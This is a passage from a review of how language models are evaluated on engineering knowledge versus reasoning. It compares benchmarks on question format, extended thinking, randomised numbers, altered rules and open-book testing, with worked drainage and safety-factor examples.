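| Single-choice | 0.740 | 0.805 | 0.695 | 0.974 (Qwen-Plus only) |
| Open, partial credit, Qwen-Plus as judge | 0.482 | 0.561 | 0.522 | 0.715 |
| Open, partial credit, GPT-6 Sol as judge | 0.520 | 0.572 | 0.525 | 0.553 |
| Open, all-or-nothing, Qwen-Plus as judge | 0.219 | 0.140 | 0.059 | 0.180 (Qwen-Plus only) |

When all questions were single-choice, the average reasoning score rose to 0.695, only 4.5 points below the memory score. The same reasoning questions averaged 0.524 in their original form, which had several right options. Most of the apparent weakness in reasoning therefore came from the question format.

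The most striking result is in the application column, where Qwen-Plus picked the right answer from four options 97 percent of the time but covered every key point in only 18 percent of its open answers. The two formats used different samples of items from the same level, so the content should be similar. Recognising a sensible diagnosis is evidently much easier than writing a complete one. The wrong options may also have been too easy to dismiss, although the researchers checked that length and numbers did not give the answer away.

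The ranking of memory and comprehension also depends on the question format and scoring rule. Comprehension scores are higher than memory scores on single-choice questions and with partial credit, but lower under the all-or-nothing rule. Reference answers get longer from memory to reasoning, so a rule that requires every point favours the items with the shortest answers. The researchers therefore describe the levels as types of demand rather than steps of increasing difficulty.

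Reasoning scores were still lower than comprehension scores in 51 of 52 comparisons across models, formats and judges. This gap could arise without any weakness in reasoning, because a reasoning item also tests more facts. It lists four statements, and the model has to decide which ones are true. A model that judges each statement correctly 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, gets all four right only 0.9⁴ = 66 percent of the time, which is close to the observed 0.695. When the researchers gave credit for individual options in the full benchmark, using a standard measure called F1, the reasoning score rose from 0.507 to 0.853 and exceeded the comprehension score for 17 of the 18 models.

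So the level scores can't show how much models reason. *Pre-Flight*'s split into recall and reasoning questions has a similar weakness, since the two kinds may not cover the same rules. *IndustrialKnowEval* comes closer to a matched design because each set of four questions shares a source text. Restricting the comparison to the 9,554 texts that kept all four questions hardly changed the scores. But Qwen-Plus was instructed to test a different piece of knowledge with each question, so a model may fail the reasoning question because it lacks a fact that the memory question didn't test.

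### Specific values are the weakest point

The most useful result for the recall hypothesis comes from the memory level. In one of its task types, which the researchers call "data extraction", the models must recall a number that the source reported and pick it from four options, without seeing the source.

On the single-choice test, models averaged 0.538 on the value questions and at least 0.641 on every type of comprehension and reasoning question. If models guess at random whenever they can't recall the value, a score of 0.538 implies that they recalled it only about 38 percent of the time. The best models have the same weakness. In the full benchmark, GPT-6 Sol got 26 percent of the value questions wrong, but only 4 to 7 percent of the other kinds of memory question. GPT-5 got 43 percent of the value questions wrong and 10 to 22 percent of the other kinds.

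A theory of verbatim recall doesn't predict this, because a model that had stored the passage should be able to supply its numbers as well as its words. The benchmark's check for copied wording in the open answers found very little, which is also evidence against verbatim recall.

The pattern fits a model that has learned what many documents have in common but lost details that only a few contain. One question is about the best pH for treating acidic wastewater that contains manganese with a coagulant made from red mud, a waste product of aluminium refining. The correct answer is 8, which DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen-Plus chose. GPT-5 chose 4, and the researchers suggest that it drew on general knowledge of acidic wastewater instead of knowledge of this specific treatment.

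Another question is which standard sets out the principles for describing data about vehicle batteries, and the four options are document numbers that look almost the same. Thirteen of the 18 models got it wrong, close to the 13.5 expected if all of them had guessed.

These results do not rule out recall of values that many texts repeat, such as the 1.5 safety factor. The reviewers tried to remove questions whose answers appear in only one document, but the wastewater item suggests that some remained. Either way, an engineer may find that a model discusses a standard fluently but gets its numbers wrong.

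### Machine-written questions and answers

*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) labels its questions by task and difficulty. It has 50 questions for every combination of subfield, task type and difficulty level. With 55 subfields across nine engineering fields, seven task types and three difficulty levels, the total is 57,750. Seven models answered a sample of about a tenth of the questions, and three judge models scored the answers from 1 to 5.

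Every model scored highest on definitions and lowest on design questions. GPT-5 scored 4.71 on definitions and 4.48 overall, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.38 and 2.96. The gap between the best and worst question types was about 0.55 points for the strongest models and more than 0.93 for the small ones. Aerospace was among the hardest fields for most models.

Scores by difficulty label follow a similar pattern. GPT-5 lost only 0.06 points between undergraduate and graduate questions, while models with seven or eight billion parameters lost 0.30 to 0.32. If the strong models had mainly been recalling textbook definitions, we would expect their scores to fall more. But professional questions were easier than graduate ones, so the labels may not track difficulty very well. Design answers are also long and open-ended, so a judge can find more to fault in them than in a definition.

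The "CODE" category should have been especially relevant to engineering documents, but its meaning is unclear. The description of the task types defines it as guidance on codes and standards, with attention to the edition and jurisdiction, while the difficulty guide describes it as writing scripts and functions. Naser and colleagues discuss the results as if the questions were about programming, so the scores can't be used as evidence about knowledge of standards.

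The larger problem is that OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini wrote both the questions and the reference answers, and no human has yet verified the answers. A high score therefore means that three other models judged a model's answers to match GPT-5 Mini's. GPT-5 came first. It may simply be the best of the seven models, but it also comes from the same company as the question writer and one of the judges. This weakens the paper's claim that the question writer, the tested models and the judges have no training process in common.

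Naser and colleagues reply that if a reference answer were wrong, the strongest models would disagree with it, giving the right answer and losing marks. Only 1.7 percent of the questions showed this pattern, and the paper treats that as an upper limit on the share of wrong reference answers. But strong models can share mistakes, as they did on *SuperGPQA*, and a shared error would look like agreement here.

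*IndustrialKnowEval* also relies on machine-written questions, but it traces each answer to a source text. As a further check, the researchers had a rival model, Claude Opus 5.5, write 300 new questions from 100 of the same texts. The ranking of 12 models stayed similar, and Qwen models had no detectable advantage on questions that Qwen-Plus had written. These results are evidence against favouritism, but they provide little evidence about whether the labels are right.

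### Switching extended thinking on and off

For the second design, *IndustrialKnowEval* drew 500 reasoning-level and 500 application-level questions from each industry. It tested 11 models again with a prompt to think step by step. For models with a thinking mode, it also switched that mode on or raised it from its lowest setting to the default.

On the Chinese questions, thinking raised the average score by 0.028 at the reasoning level and 0.006 at the application level, but the effect varied widely by model. The tiny Qwen3-0.6B gained 0.092 on reasoning and GPT-5 gained 0.016, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.034. In aerospace, thinking raised scores on reasoning questions by 0.029 in Chinese but lowered them by 0.029 in English.

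The set-up may have understated the effect for some models. The prompt includes an instruction to think step by step, but at the reasoning level it also includes an instruction to output only the answer letters. A model with a thinking mode can still think before answering. GPT-4.1 has no such mode, so it may have written no steps in either condition.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers didn't run the memory and comprehension questions with extended thinking, so we can't tell whether thinking improved scores more on the reasoning questions.

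An older comparison appears to show that thinking helps in science but not in engineering. *The Ever-Evolving Science Exam* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models in July 2025 on 500 questions from a private pool of more than 100,000. In natural sciences, DeepSeek-R1, which thinks before it answers, scored 0.3632, about 0.10 higher than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't and scored 0.2624. In engineering and technology, the two models scored almost the same, with 0.3180 for R1 and 0.3197 for V3.

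The paper doesn't give the number of questions in each of its five disciplines. If the questions are split about evenly, each discipline has about 100, and the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.065 if their results are independent. The gain in natural sciences is then about one and a half standard errors from zero. The relevant contrast, between the two disciplines, is 0.10 with a standard error of about 0.09. The true errors are probably smaller because both models answered the same questions, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between their answers, the contrast would not be statistically significant.

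The contrast also appears across more models, but its size depends on which models are compared. The six thinking models averaged 0.118 more than the three best non-thinking models in natural sciences and 0.004 more in engineering (again calculated from the published scores). Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4.1, which scored almost the same overall, raises the engineering difference to 0.040. Using more models does not remove the error from having so few questions. R1 and V3 are also different models, not one model with thinking switched on and off, so their training could account for part of any difference.

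### Thinking about aircraft maintenance

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, on aircraft maintenance, in *CAMB*. It has 6,974 multiple-choice questions about 12 aircraft types, along with some smaller tasks. Several of the models they tested can run with or without extended thinking, or come in a separate version for each.

| Model | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
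| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 62.2% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57.4% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, separate versions of July 2025 | 63.4% | 68.9% |

Thinking did not raise the score in any of these comparisons. With this many questions, a difference of 5.4 points is far too large to be sampling error, although the July versions differ in more than their use of thinking. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for Qwen3-235B-A22B, 62.22 percent with thinking and 62.04 without, which would make the small loss a tiny gain. It also reports a gain of 1.2 points for Qwen3-32B. On balance, thinking made little difference or lowered scores somewhat.

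The sample question suggests why. It asks in which of four places in the aircraft a certain DC power control component is installed. A mechanic would look this up. If a model doesn't know the answer, thinking longer won't bring it any closer, and may lead it to replace a correct first guess with a wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that thinking didn't help on these maintenance questions because the models lacked knowledge and confused concepts. They support this with a second experiment, in which thinking mostly did help the models on nine subjects from CMMLU, a general test of knowledge in Chinese.

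The fault-tree task in the same benchmark is closer to engineering reasoning. The model is given the history of a real fault and has to identify the next likely causes. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 38 with thinking and 44 without, and the July versions scored 50 with thinking and 58 without. With only 50 cases, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Still, the scores show no sign of the clear advantage one would hope for from thinking in a diagnostic task.

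In another task, the model sees a fault and an entry from the maintenance manual and decides whether they match. Thinking raised the accuracy of Qwen3-235B-A22B from 69 to 79 percent and that of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 42 to 78 percent. Three-quarters of the pairs don't match, so a model that always answered "no" would score 75 percent. The gains may therefore come mainly from answering "yes" less often, rather than from making better use of the manual entry. For the July versions, the thinking model did worse than the non-thinking one.

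### What a small gain can mean

These small gains are only weak evidence for the recall hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts them, but so do at least two other explanations.

The model may lack the knowledge a question needs, which seems the most likely explanation for the aircraft questions. Another result from *IndustrialKnowEval* fits this explanation. The researchers had GPT-5 answer each reasoning question five times, with thinking set to the minimum. On 89 percent of the questions, it was either right all five times or wrong all five times. It got about 37 percent of the Chinese questions wrong on every attempt. Random errors would vary more between attempts, whereas a missing fact, a learned error or a faulty answer key would produce this consistency.

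Alternatively, the model may already be reasoning when the extra thinking is supposedly absent. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added the words "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models. On closed-book factual questions, the phrase improved gpt-oss-20b's recall by 1.1 and 1.3 points. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the models gained nothing. The researchers' explanation is that these models already reason well on mathematics without the reminder, so the lack of a gain does not show that mathematics needs less reasoning than factual recall.

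A model can also reason without writing anything down. The margin-of-safety question about the 120 kN load takes one multiplication, one division and one subtraction, and a strong model may well get from the numbers to 0.10 in a single step. Extended thinking would then not raise its score, even though the model had reasoned.

When a model already scores near the maximum, extended thinking may have no room to improve its results. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Gemma 4 31B scored almost the same with and without thinking on four tasks that it did almost perfectly.

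Extended thinking can improve a derivation when the model has the right knowledge. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) gives an example involving a particle in a two-dimensional potential, V = ½kr² + (3/2)kr²cos²θ. Without thinking, Qwen3-8B treated the potential as equally stiff in all directions and applied the familiar formula for that case, which didn't fit. With thinking, it corrected the error by rewriting the expression and recognizing that the stiffness depends on direction. Since r cos θ is x, the potential equals ½(4k)x² + ½ky², which describes a spring four times as stiff along the x-axis as along the y-axis. This single example doesn't show how often thinking corrects such errors.

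A large gain from extended thinking may reflect better recall, especially of obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones.

Scores can also depend on how often a model attempts an answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that thinking helped most models more on questions that combine several facts than on questions about one fact, as we would expect if thinking helps models reason. But with minimal thinking, GPT-5 declined to answer 75 percent of the questions that combine several facts, so some of its improvement with more thinking may have come from attempting more of them.

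Averages also understate how much thinking helps on the questions where it could matter. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 reasoning questions correctly in either mode and lacks a necessary fact for another 40. Thinking could then help only on the remaining ten. If it corrects three of those, the average gain is 0.03, about what *IndustrialKnowEval* found, even though thinking corrected 30% of the answers it could have. Thinking can also turn right answers into wrong ones, so evaluators should report the number of changes in each direction.

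A better test pairs each multi-step question with a recall question about the same fact, and poses both questions with and without extended thinking. The table shows the expected results for each pair if thinking makes no difference to the multi-step question.

| Why thinking adds nothing | Recall item | Multi-step item |
|---|---|---|
| The model remembers the finished answer | Usually right | Right, but only in a familiar version |
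| The model lacks the fact | Wrong | Wrong |
| The model works the answer out without writing steps | Right | Right, in new versions too |
| The model knows the fact but can't use it | Right | Wrong |

The last row is what the recall hypothesis predicts for questions that can't be answered from memory alone. None of these four benchmarks reports results for such pairs, so they can't show how common this pattern is. Even with the pairs, an evaluator would have to change the question to tell a remembered answer from one the model worked out silently.

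## Tests that change the numbers, the wording or the rule

If a variant requires the same knowledge as the original question, a drop in accuracy suggests that memory supplied part of the original score.

A drainage problem shows what an evaluator can change. Engineers estimate the peak flow of storm water from a small area of land with the rational method:

Q = C × i × A / 360

Q is the flow in cubic metres per second, i is the rainfall in millimetres per hour, and A is the area in hectares. C is the runoff coefficient, roughly the share of the rain that runs off instead of soaking in. With C = 0.5, rainfall of 60 mm/h and an area of 12 ha, the flow is 1.0 m³/s.

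| Change | Drainage example | What the model can no longer reuse | What it can still reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | Rainfall of 73 mm/h | The finished answer | The formula and the order of the steps |
| New wording | The same values in a different story | The text of the question | The finished answer and the formula |
| Context removed | "Find 0.5 × 60 × 12 / 360" | The engineering setting | Practice in arithmetic |
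| Altered rule | A hypothetical manual with another way to find C | The real rule | Practice in applying stated rules |

Removing the context should raise the score. The size of the gain indicates how often a model can do the calculation but can't set it up from the engineering description.

### One set of problems in four versions

*EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one of several benchmarks with that name, made the first three of these changes to a large set of engineering problems. It appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, but the 16 models it tested date from early 2025 or before.

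The benchmark has 1,760 problems at three levels. A Level 1 problem needs one formula. For example, a drone that draws 200 W for 30 minutes uses 200 × 1,800 = 360,000 J.

A Level 2 problem needs several steps. In one example, a drone flies 6 km at 30 km/h, with the first half uphill. It draws 180 W on the flat and 20 percent more on the climb. Each half takes 0.1 hours, so the flight uses 21.6 + 18.0 = 39.6 Wh. The drone's 8,000 mAh, 11.1 V battery stores 88.8 Wh, which is enough.

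Level 3 consists of 43 open-ended tasks from modelling competitions, such as planning how to use the pens on a sheep farm when nobody knows how many lambs will be born.

Most sources for the first two levels are public benchmarks, including *SuperGPQA*, so the models may have trained on many of the original questions. A language model wrote three variants of each Level 1 and Level 2 problem, and people checked them:

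- The perturbed variant changes the wording, the numbers or both.
- The knowledge-enhanced variant lists the relevant formulas, constants and unit conversions before the question.
- The mathematical-abstraction variant removes the engineering and leaves a calculation.

The table shows the average accuracy of the 16 models.

| Version | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% | 66.6% |
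| Perturbed | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Knowledge-enhanced | 85.5% | 68.6% |
| Mathematical abstraction | 89.4% | 79.2% |

Perturbing the problems lowered the models' average scores by 1.4 points at Level 1 and 5.0 points at Level 2, but the drops varied widely between models. At Level 2, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.2 points, while Mixtral 8x7B lost 8.3, GPT-4.1 Nano 9.3 and Qwen2.5-7B 11.4. At Level 1, Llama 3.3 lost 6.6 points. Zhou and colleagues take the larger drops as a sign that models match surface patterns instead of reasoning robustly.

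The drop could also come from the rewriting. The prompt for the perturbed variant includes an instruction to make the answer "as difficult as possible" while keeping it correct. If the language model that rewrote the problems followed this instruction, some of the new problems are harder than the originals, and even a model that had memorized none of the originals would score lower.

Other features of the design could hide recall. Some variants are identical to the originals because the problems seemed impossible to rewrite. Others change only the wording, so a remembered answer is still right. The 5-point drop is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much the models recalled.

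Evaluators could report number changes and wording changes separately, and have engineers solve the original and changed problems to check that they are equally hard. They could also rewrite a set of private problems in the same way. Since the models can't have memorised the private originals, any drop in scores on those problems would measure the effect of the rewriting itself.

### What the formulas and the bare mathematics add

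The knowledge-enhanced variant tests whether models fail because they can't recall a formula. Zhou and colleagues report a gain of 7.0 points at Level 2, measured from the score on the perturbed problems. Measured from the score on the original problems, the gain is 2.0 points. The smaller figure is probably fairer, because the prompt for this variant requires the original question to be repeated exactly. But the dataset also contains a knowledge-enhanced version of each perturbed problem, and 7.0 would be the right figure for that version.

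Under either interpretation, supplying the formulas fixed only a small part of the problem, because the models still got 31 percent of the Level 2 questions wrong.

Reducing the problems to bare mathematics raised the Level 2 average by another 10.6 points. Qwen2.5-7B gained the most among the models with published details. Its Level 2 scores were 48.7 percent on the original problems, 37.3 on the perturbed ones, 53.9 with formulas and 69.4 on the bare mathematics. Some of these scores are calculated from the published differences.

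This pattern is what the recall hypothesis predicts for questions with several steps, because the models had the formulas in front of them and still couldn't set up the calculation. But the mathematical variant does much more than remove the story. One example in the prompt begins with a floating platform 2 m wide that sinks 0.01 m under a load of 60 kg, and asks for its length. An engineer has to see that the displaced water must weigh as much as the load. In the mathematical version, all that remains is

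60 / (2 × 0.01 × 1,000) = 3.

Whoever wrote this version has already done the engineering, so the gain combines the effect of every step between reading the problem and doing the arithmetic. It can't show which of those steps the model failed.

### Open-ended tasks and subfields

At Level 3, Zhou and colleagues changed only the wording. The models' average score barely changed, from 5.37 to 5.34 out of 10. GPT-4.1, the best model, went from 7.11 to 7.00, and human experts went from 8.73 to 8.74. The researchers conclude that there is no sign of contamination.

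That conclusion is too strong. The result shows that the models did not depend on the exact text. But many of the competitions took place years before the models were trained, and a model that had learned a winning entry's approach could use it however the task was worded.

Large models scored above 85 percent in chemical and biological engineering, 70 to 80 percent in physical and structural engineering, and 60 to 70 percent in systems and control. Added formulas helped most with chemical and biological problems and least with systems and control problems. The researchers suggest that chemical and biological problems rely more on standard formulas, while control problems need longer chains of reasoning.

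This ranking conflicts with *SuperGPQA*'s results, where strong models did far better in control engineering than in civil engineering. The two benchmarks group the fields differently and use different questions, so neither ranking is strong evidence about the fields themselves.

### Randomised numbers and harder arithmetic

The largest drops come from a science benchmark, *SciDA* (Zhou, Miao and colleagues, 2025), which contains about 1,000 numerical Olympiad-level problems. For each problem, annotators marked the numbers that could change, set a range for each, and wrote a program that computes the answer from them. The researchers tested 14 models on the original numbers and on five random sets of new numbers.

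OpenAI's o3 scored 52.2 percent overall with the original numbers and 36.9 percent with random ones. The table breaks this down by subject.

| Subject | o3, original numbers | o3, random numbers | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 82.3% | 49.7% | 32.6 |
| Chemistry | 49.0% | 32.7% | 16.3 |
| Mathematics | 55.2% | 41.7% | 13.5 |
| Physics | 37.4% | 28.3% | 9.1 |

Drops this large are not sampling error, and every model had one. The researchers conclude that contamination is widespread.

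Harder arithmetic is another possible explanation, because the numbers in Olympiad problems often cancel neatly and random numbers don't. *SciDA* controls for this well by running Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without a code interpreter, which does the arithmetic for the model.

| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Original numbers | Random numbers | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without interpreter | 46.1% | 27.0% | 19.1 |
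| With interpreter | 49.8% | 38.3% | 11.6 |

The interpreter added about 4 points on the original numbers and 11 on the random ones, which removed about two fifths of the drop. The arithmetic must therefore have been harder with random numbers. The remaining 11.6 points may be due to memory or to other causes.

The researchers also checked samples of wrong answers from o3 and GPT-4o on the randomised problems, and the results support the arithmetic explanation. In every subject except biology, at least two thirds of the errors were calculation errors, including unit mistakes and lost precision, in otherwise sound solutions. A model that had only memorised the original answers would more often lack a valid method.

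*Robust Reasoning Benchmark (2026)* changes the structure of the problem text with 13 fixed transformations, because when a model fails after a change of numbers, an evaluator can't tell whether its logic or its arithmetic went wrong. All the open-weight models tested lost accuracy, and the leading commercial ones held up better. But a model has to decode the transformed text before it can solve the problem, which adds another difficulty. The researchers therefore also gave models several unaltered problems in one prompt and marked only the last.

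### Values that make no sense

In *SciDA*, biology scores fell by the most points for all 13 models with published subject scores. Contamination is a poor explanation for this, because more than a fifth of the problems are private or original, and that share is higher in biology and chemistry than in the other subjects. If the models had mainly been remembering published answers, we would expect biology scores to fall less.

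Part of the reason could be that the benchmark samples each variable independently and uniformly between a minimum and a maximum. That works for a mass and a speed, but many quantities depend on one another. If a genetics problem gives the frequencies of three variants of a gene, they have to add up to one, and independent draws almost never will. The problem then contradicts itself, and a model that detects the contradiction still cannot give a correct answer because there isn't one.

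Faulty answer programs could have a similar effect. A program with a mistake may give the published answer for the original numbers but wrong answers for others. The annotators checked that each program ran and gave valid results on five sets of values. This check would catch crashes but might miss a wrong formula.

To control for both issues, researchers can sample only values that could occur together and have people solve some of the new versions by hand. Comparing the drop on the private problems with the drop on the public ones would then show more directly how much of the drop comes from contamination.

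### Problems built from templates

*EngTrace*, which first appeared as EngChain, includes both of these safeguards. Domain experts wrote its 150 templates, short programs that generate a problem and its full solution. Each template redraws its values until they are physically possible, so that, for example, probabilities add up to exactly one and loads on beams stay within what the beam can carry. Three experts certified each template and solved one of its problems by hand before seeing the official solution. Of the 504 hand solutions that gave a comparable number, 459 matched the official answer to within 1 percent.

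One of the easy templates generates drainage problems that use the rational method. It works as follows:

1. The program chooses at random between a catchment with one land use and a catchment with two.
2. It draws a runoff coefficient for each land use from a published range, along with the areas and the rainfall. It raises the minimum rainfall for small catchments so that the flow doesn't become trivially small.
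3. It computes the answer and every intermediate value.
4. It checks that the flow lies between 0.1 and 6.0 m³/s, and writes out the question and the solution.

Suppose that the program draws two land uses, 6.0 ha with a coefficient of 0.80 and 4.0 ha with a coefficient of 0.30, and rainfall of 72 mm/h. The solver first has to weight the coefficients by area:

C = (0.80 × 6.0 + 0.30 × 4.0) / 10.0 = 0.600

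Q = 0.600 × 72 × 10.0 / 360 = 1.20 m³/s

Having two land uses instead of one changes the steps as well as the numbers. In 92 of the 150 templates, the problems follow at least two lines of reasoning.

The two computed values, 0.600 and 1.20, are the milestones of this problem. The evaluation program looks for each milestone in the model's response and accepts a value within 0.5 percent. A judge model assesses any milestone the program can't find, and another check recomputes any arithmetic shown in the response. A model that takes the plain average of the coefficients gets 0.55 and a flow of 1.10, so its response lacks the first milestone. A model that writes 0.600 and then 1.02 has made a slip in the last step.

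The question gives the formula and the coefficients, so this template tests very little recall. The model has to supply the area weighting and do the arithmetic.

### How newer models do on new numbers

*EngTrace* tested much newer models than *SciDA* did. It gave each model 15 problems from every template, generated from a private random seed.

| Model | Accuracy | Templates with all 15 problems right |
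|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 87% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 31% |

The larger GPT-5.4 reached 99.7 percent on a subset of the problems. These scores are strong evidence against the simplest version of the recall hypothesis, because the problems had new numbers and the models had no finished answers to reproduce.

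As the last column shows, no model failed all 15 problems from more than five templates, so even gpt-oss-20b could usually solve a given type of problem at least once. It mostly solves a type of problem inconsistently rather than not at all, which testing a single version of each problem would not reveal. Three experts read 137 wrong answers from four models and attributed most of them to calculation slips, although gpt-oss-20b also made many conceptual errors, such as choosing the wrong formula.

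*EngTrace* also tested several other explanations from this section. Rewording 275 of the problems without changing the numbers did not significantly change any model's score. Adding a code interpreter changed the scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini by no more than 5 points, so arithmetic was not limiting their scores much. Supplying the governing equations raised gpt-oss-20b's score by 6.8 points and changed the other two models' scores by no more than 5. A missing formula was a real obstacle only for gpt-oss-20b, the weakest of the three, and part of its gain came from returning fewer empty answers.

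These results don't show that the models reason about unfamiliar engineering, because the experts based the templates on standard textbooks. The benchmark has no original problems with familiar numbers for comparison, so it can't measure a drop in performance. Its problems are also much easier than Olympiad problems, so the contrast with *SciDA* doesn't measure progress between 2025 and 2026. Its five branches of engineering don't include aerospace or mining.

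Checking the steps also has limits. The arithmetic check found at least one suspect calculation in 23 percent of Qwen3-235B's correct answers, and nearly all the flags that an expert reviewed, across models, were real errors. Wrong rules are harder to catch. When the researchers planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers, the automatic checks found none, and each of the four judge models caught about a third at most.

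Models did not rely much on exact wording in a legal test either, though legal questions differ a great deal from engineering ones. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs (2025)* replaced the case citations in court opinions with invented ones, which changed about 10 percent of the typical text. The models' score on choosing the right summary of a ruling fell from 0.744 to 0.728.

### Altered rules

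A model that remembers the right formula and can calculate will pass every test described so far but may still fail an altered-rule item.

The drainage problem is easy to adapt. Suppose that a hypothetical manual requires engineers to apply the highest runoff coefficient in a catchment to its whole area, with no weighting. For the same land and rainfall, the flow is

0.80 × 72 × 10.0 / 360 = 1.60 m³/s.

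A model that still weights the coefficients, as the real rule requires, answers 1.20. The altered rule is slightly easier than the real one because it skips a step, so greater difficulty can't explain a drop in accuracy.

*Inverse Scaling (2023)* included a task with prompts such as "Redefine π as 462", followed by a question about the first digit of π. The smallest models did better than chance, but in over half of the model families the largest model scored at or below chance. These included Chinchilla and PaLM, the two largest models tested. The researchers had expected this because they thought larger models would be more confident in the usual meaning.

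*Reasoning or Reciting?* systematically compared how models perform under standard and altered conditions. It tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 on 11 tasks, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models (2023)*. The models did substantially worse under the altered conditions, with or without step-by-step prompting, but mostly still did better than chance.

Its most useful contribution for engineering is a comprehension check, a simple extra question that tests whether the model understood the altered condition. GPT-4 usually passed the check and still did worse on the task, so misunderstanding can't explain most of its drop in performance. All of these models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

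### Recent tests with altered physics and old laws

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds (2026)* is closer to engineering than earlier work. It places models in invented worlds with different physical laws, which they must work out from observations and use to make predictions. If a model applies real physics to the invented world, the evaluators count that as evidence about how it reasons.

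*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given (2026)* gives the clearest numbers. It tested eight models that interpret video by giving them a physical scale for a scene and asking for quantities in real units, then changing the scale. If the stated scale becomes ten times larger, a model that relies on it should give an answer ten times larger. For four of the eight models, the typical answer grew only about fivefold. Every model was most accurate at the real scale.

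The models' answers evidently combined the stated scale with prior expectations of how the scene should look. The stated scale had the least effect on ordinary internet footage, and for most models its effect was strongest when the researchers had removed the background. This fits a memory-based explanation, since a familiar scene gives more clues about its true size.

The researchers also checked whether missing knowledge could explain the models' errors. Using simulated scenes, they asked two of the models by what factor an outcome would change, a question that needs no units. They concluded that both models knew the relevant law but didn't apply it when the answer had to be in physical units.

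None of these tests alters an engineering code. The closest template for such a test comes from law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law? (2026)* uses old and new versions of Chinese civil law. Both versions are real, and the date of the case decides which applies. Separate questions first test whether the model can tell which version a provision comes from and whether it knows the rules on when each version takes effect. The model then does the main task with no hint, a weak hint or a strong one.

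Engineering standards also go through editions, so an evaluator could copy this design. A question might describe a mine or an aircraft part that engineers approved under an earlier edition and ask whether it met the requirements of the time. The model would have no reason to reject the older rule as false. But the older edition may also be in the training data, so the model could answer correctly by recalling the old rule. Stating that rule in the question removes the need to recall it, but the model may still have seen it in training.

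### When the model is right to keep the real rule

A model that refuses to follow a false rule may be behaving well, and in engineering it often should refuse. *TokenMem (2026)*, which is about making models follow supplied text, uses passages that a language model altered to support a wrong answer. One says that a car engine turns the energy in its fuel into nuclear energy through "fission-like reactions". The researchers count an answer as compliant if it agrees with the passage, although a mechanic would want the model to reject it.

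The method for writing these passages is still good. The writer changes only the key facts, keeps the style and structure of a correct text, and checks that the passage clearly supports the intended answer and doesn't accidentally support the true one. An altered engineering rule needs the same check, because a model can reasonably apply the real rule if the altered one is ambiguous.

Besides labelling the rule as hypothetical, the evaluator should add a comprehension question. According to *Better Think Thrice (2026)*, a model must interpret a changed premise and then infer its consequence. For the drainage item, the evaluator can ask which coefficient the hypothetical manual assigns to the whole catchment. If the model answers 0.80 and then reports a flow of 1.20, it understood the rule but failed to use it.

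In longer answers, a model may accept the altered rule at first and later stop following it. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports "premise drift" as a recurring fault in models' answers to 220 open-ended what-if questions. An evaluator should therefore check that the whole calculation follows the altered rule, not just that the model repeats the rule at the start.

The marking should also distinguish between kinds of failure. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models (2025)* scores answers about altered physics from 0 to 3. A model gets 3 for applying the new law correctly, 2 for trying to apply it but making a significant error, and 1 for falling back on real physics. Refusals and irrelevant answers both get 0. Engineering tests would do better to record refusals separately, since objecting to an unsafe rule is very different from giving an irrelevant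 answer.

| Response to the drainage item | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 1.60 m³/s | The model applied the stated rule |
| 1.20 m³/s | It applied the usual area weighting |
| Another value, with a coefficient of 0.80 | It chose the right coefficient and made a slip |
| An objection to the rule | It may not have accepted the rule as hypothetical |

*MemoReason (2026)* pairs factual tasks with fictitious ones that have the same structure. A similar comparison helps to show whether memory caused the error in the drainage case. The fictitious version might concern an invented quantity on an invented material, with a rule that also takes the highest of several coefficients. The model would have no real rule to recall for it. If a model solves this version but answers 1.20 to the drainage version, it can follow a stated rule, and the remembered rule probably interfered. If it fails both, it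 has a more general problem with applying rules.

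## Tests that give the model the document

A model may answer an engineering question incorrectly because it lacks a fact or because it can't use one. An evaluator can find out which by asking the question closed-book, then again with the relevant text.

In the earlier question, a part's load of 120 kN is already an ultimate load, so a model that answers 180 kN has wrongly applied the safety factor. The evaluator then pastes in section 25.303, whose second sentence covers this case. If the model now answers 120 kN, it probably hadn't learned that sentence or had failed to recall it. If it still answers 180 kN, it failed to apply a rule it had been given.

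| Closed-book | Open-book | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The model lacked the knowledge or failed to recall it |
| Wrong | Wrong | It failed to find the relevant text, misread it or reasoned badly from it |
| Right | Right | It already knew the rule or could work out the answer |
| Right | Wrong | The text distracted or misled it |

Evaluators should report all four counts, because an average can hide them. If a document corrects ten answers and introduces errors in ten others, the score doesn't change.

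### Facts taken from a stronger model

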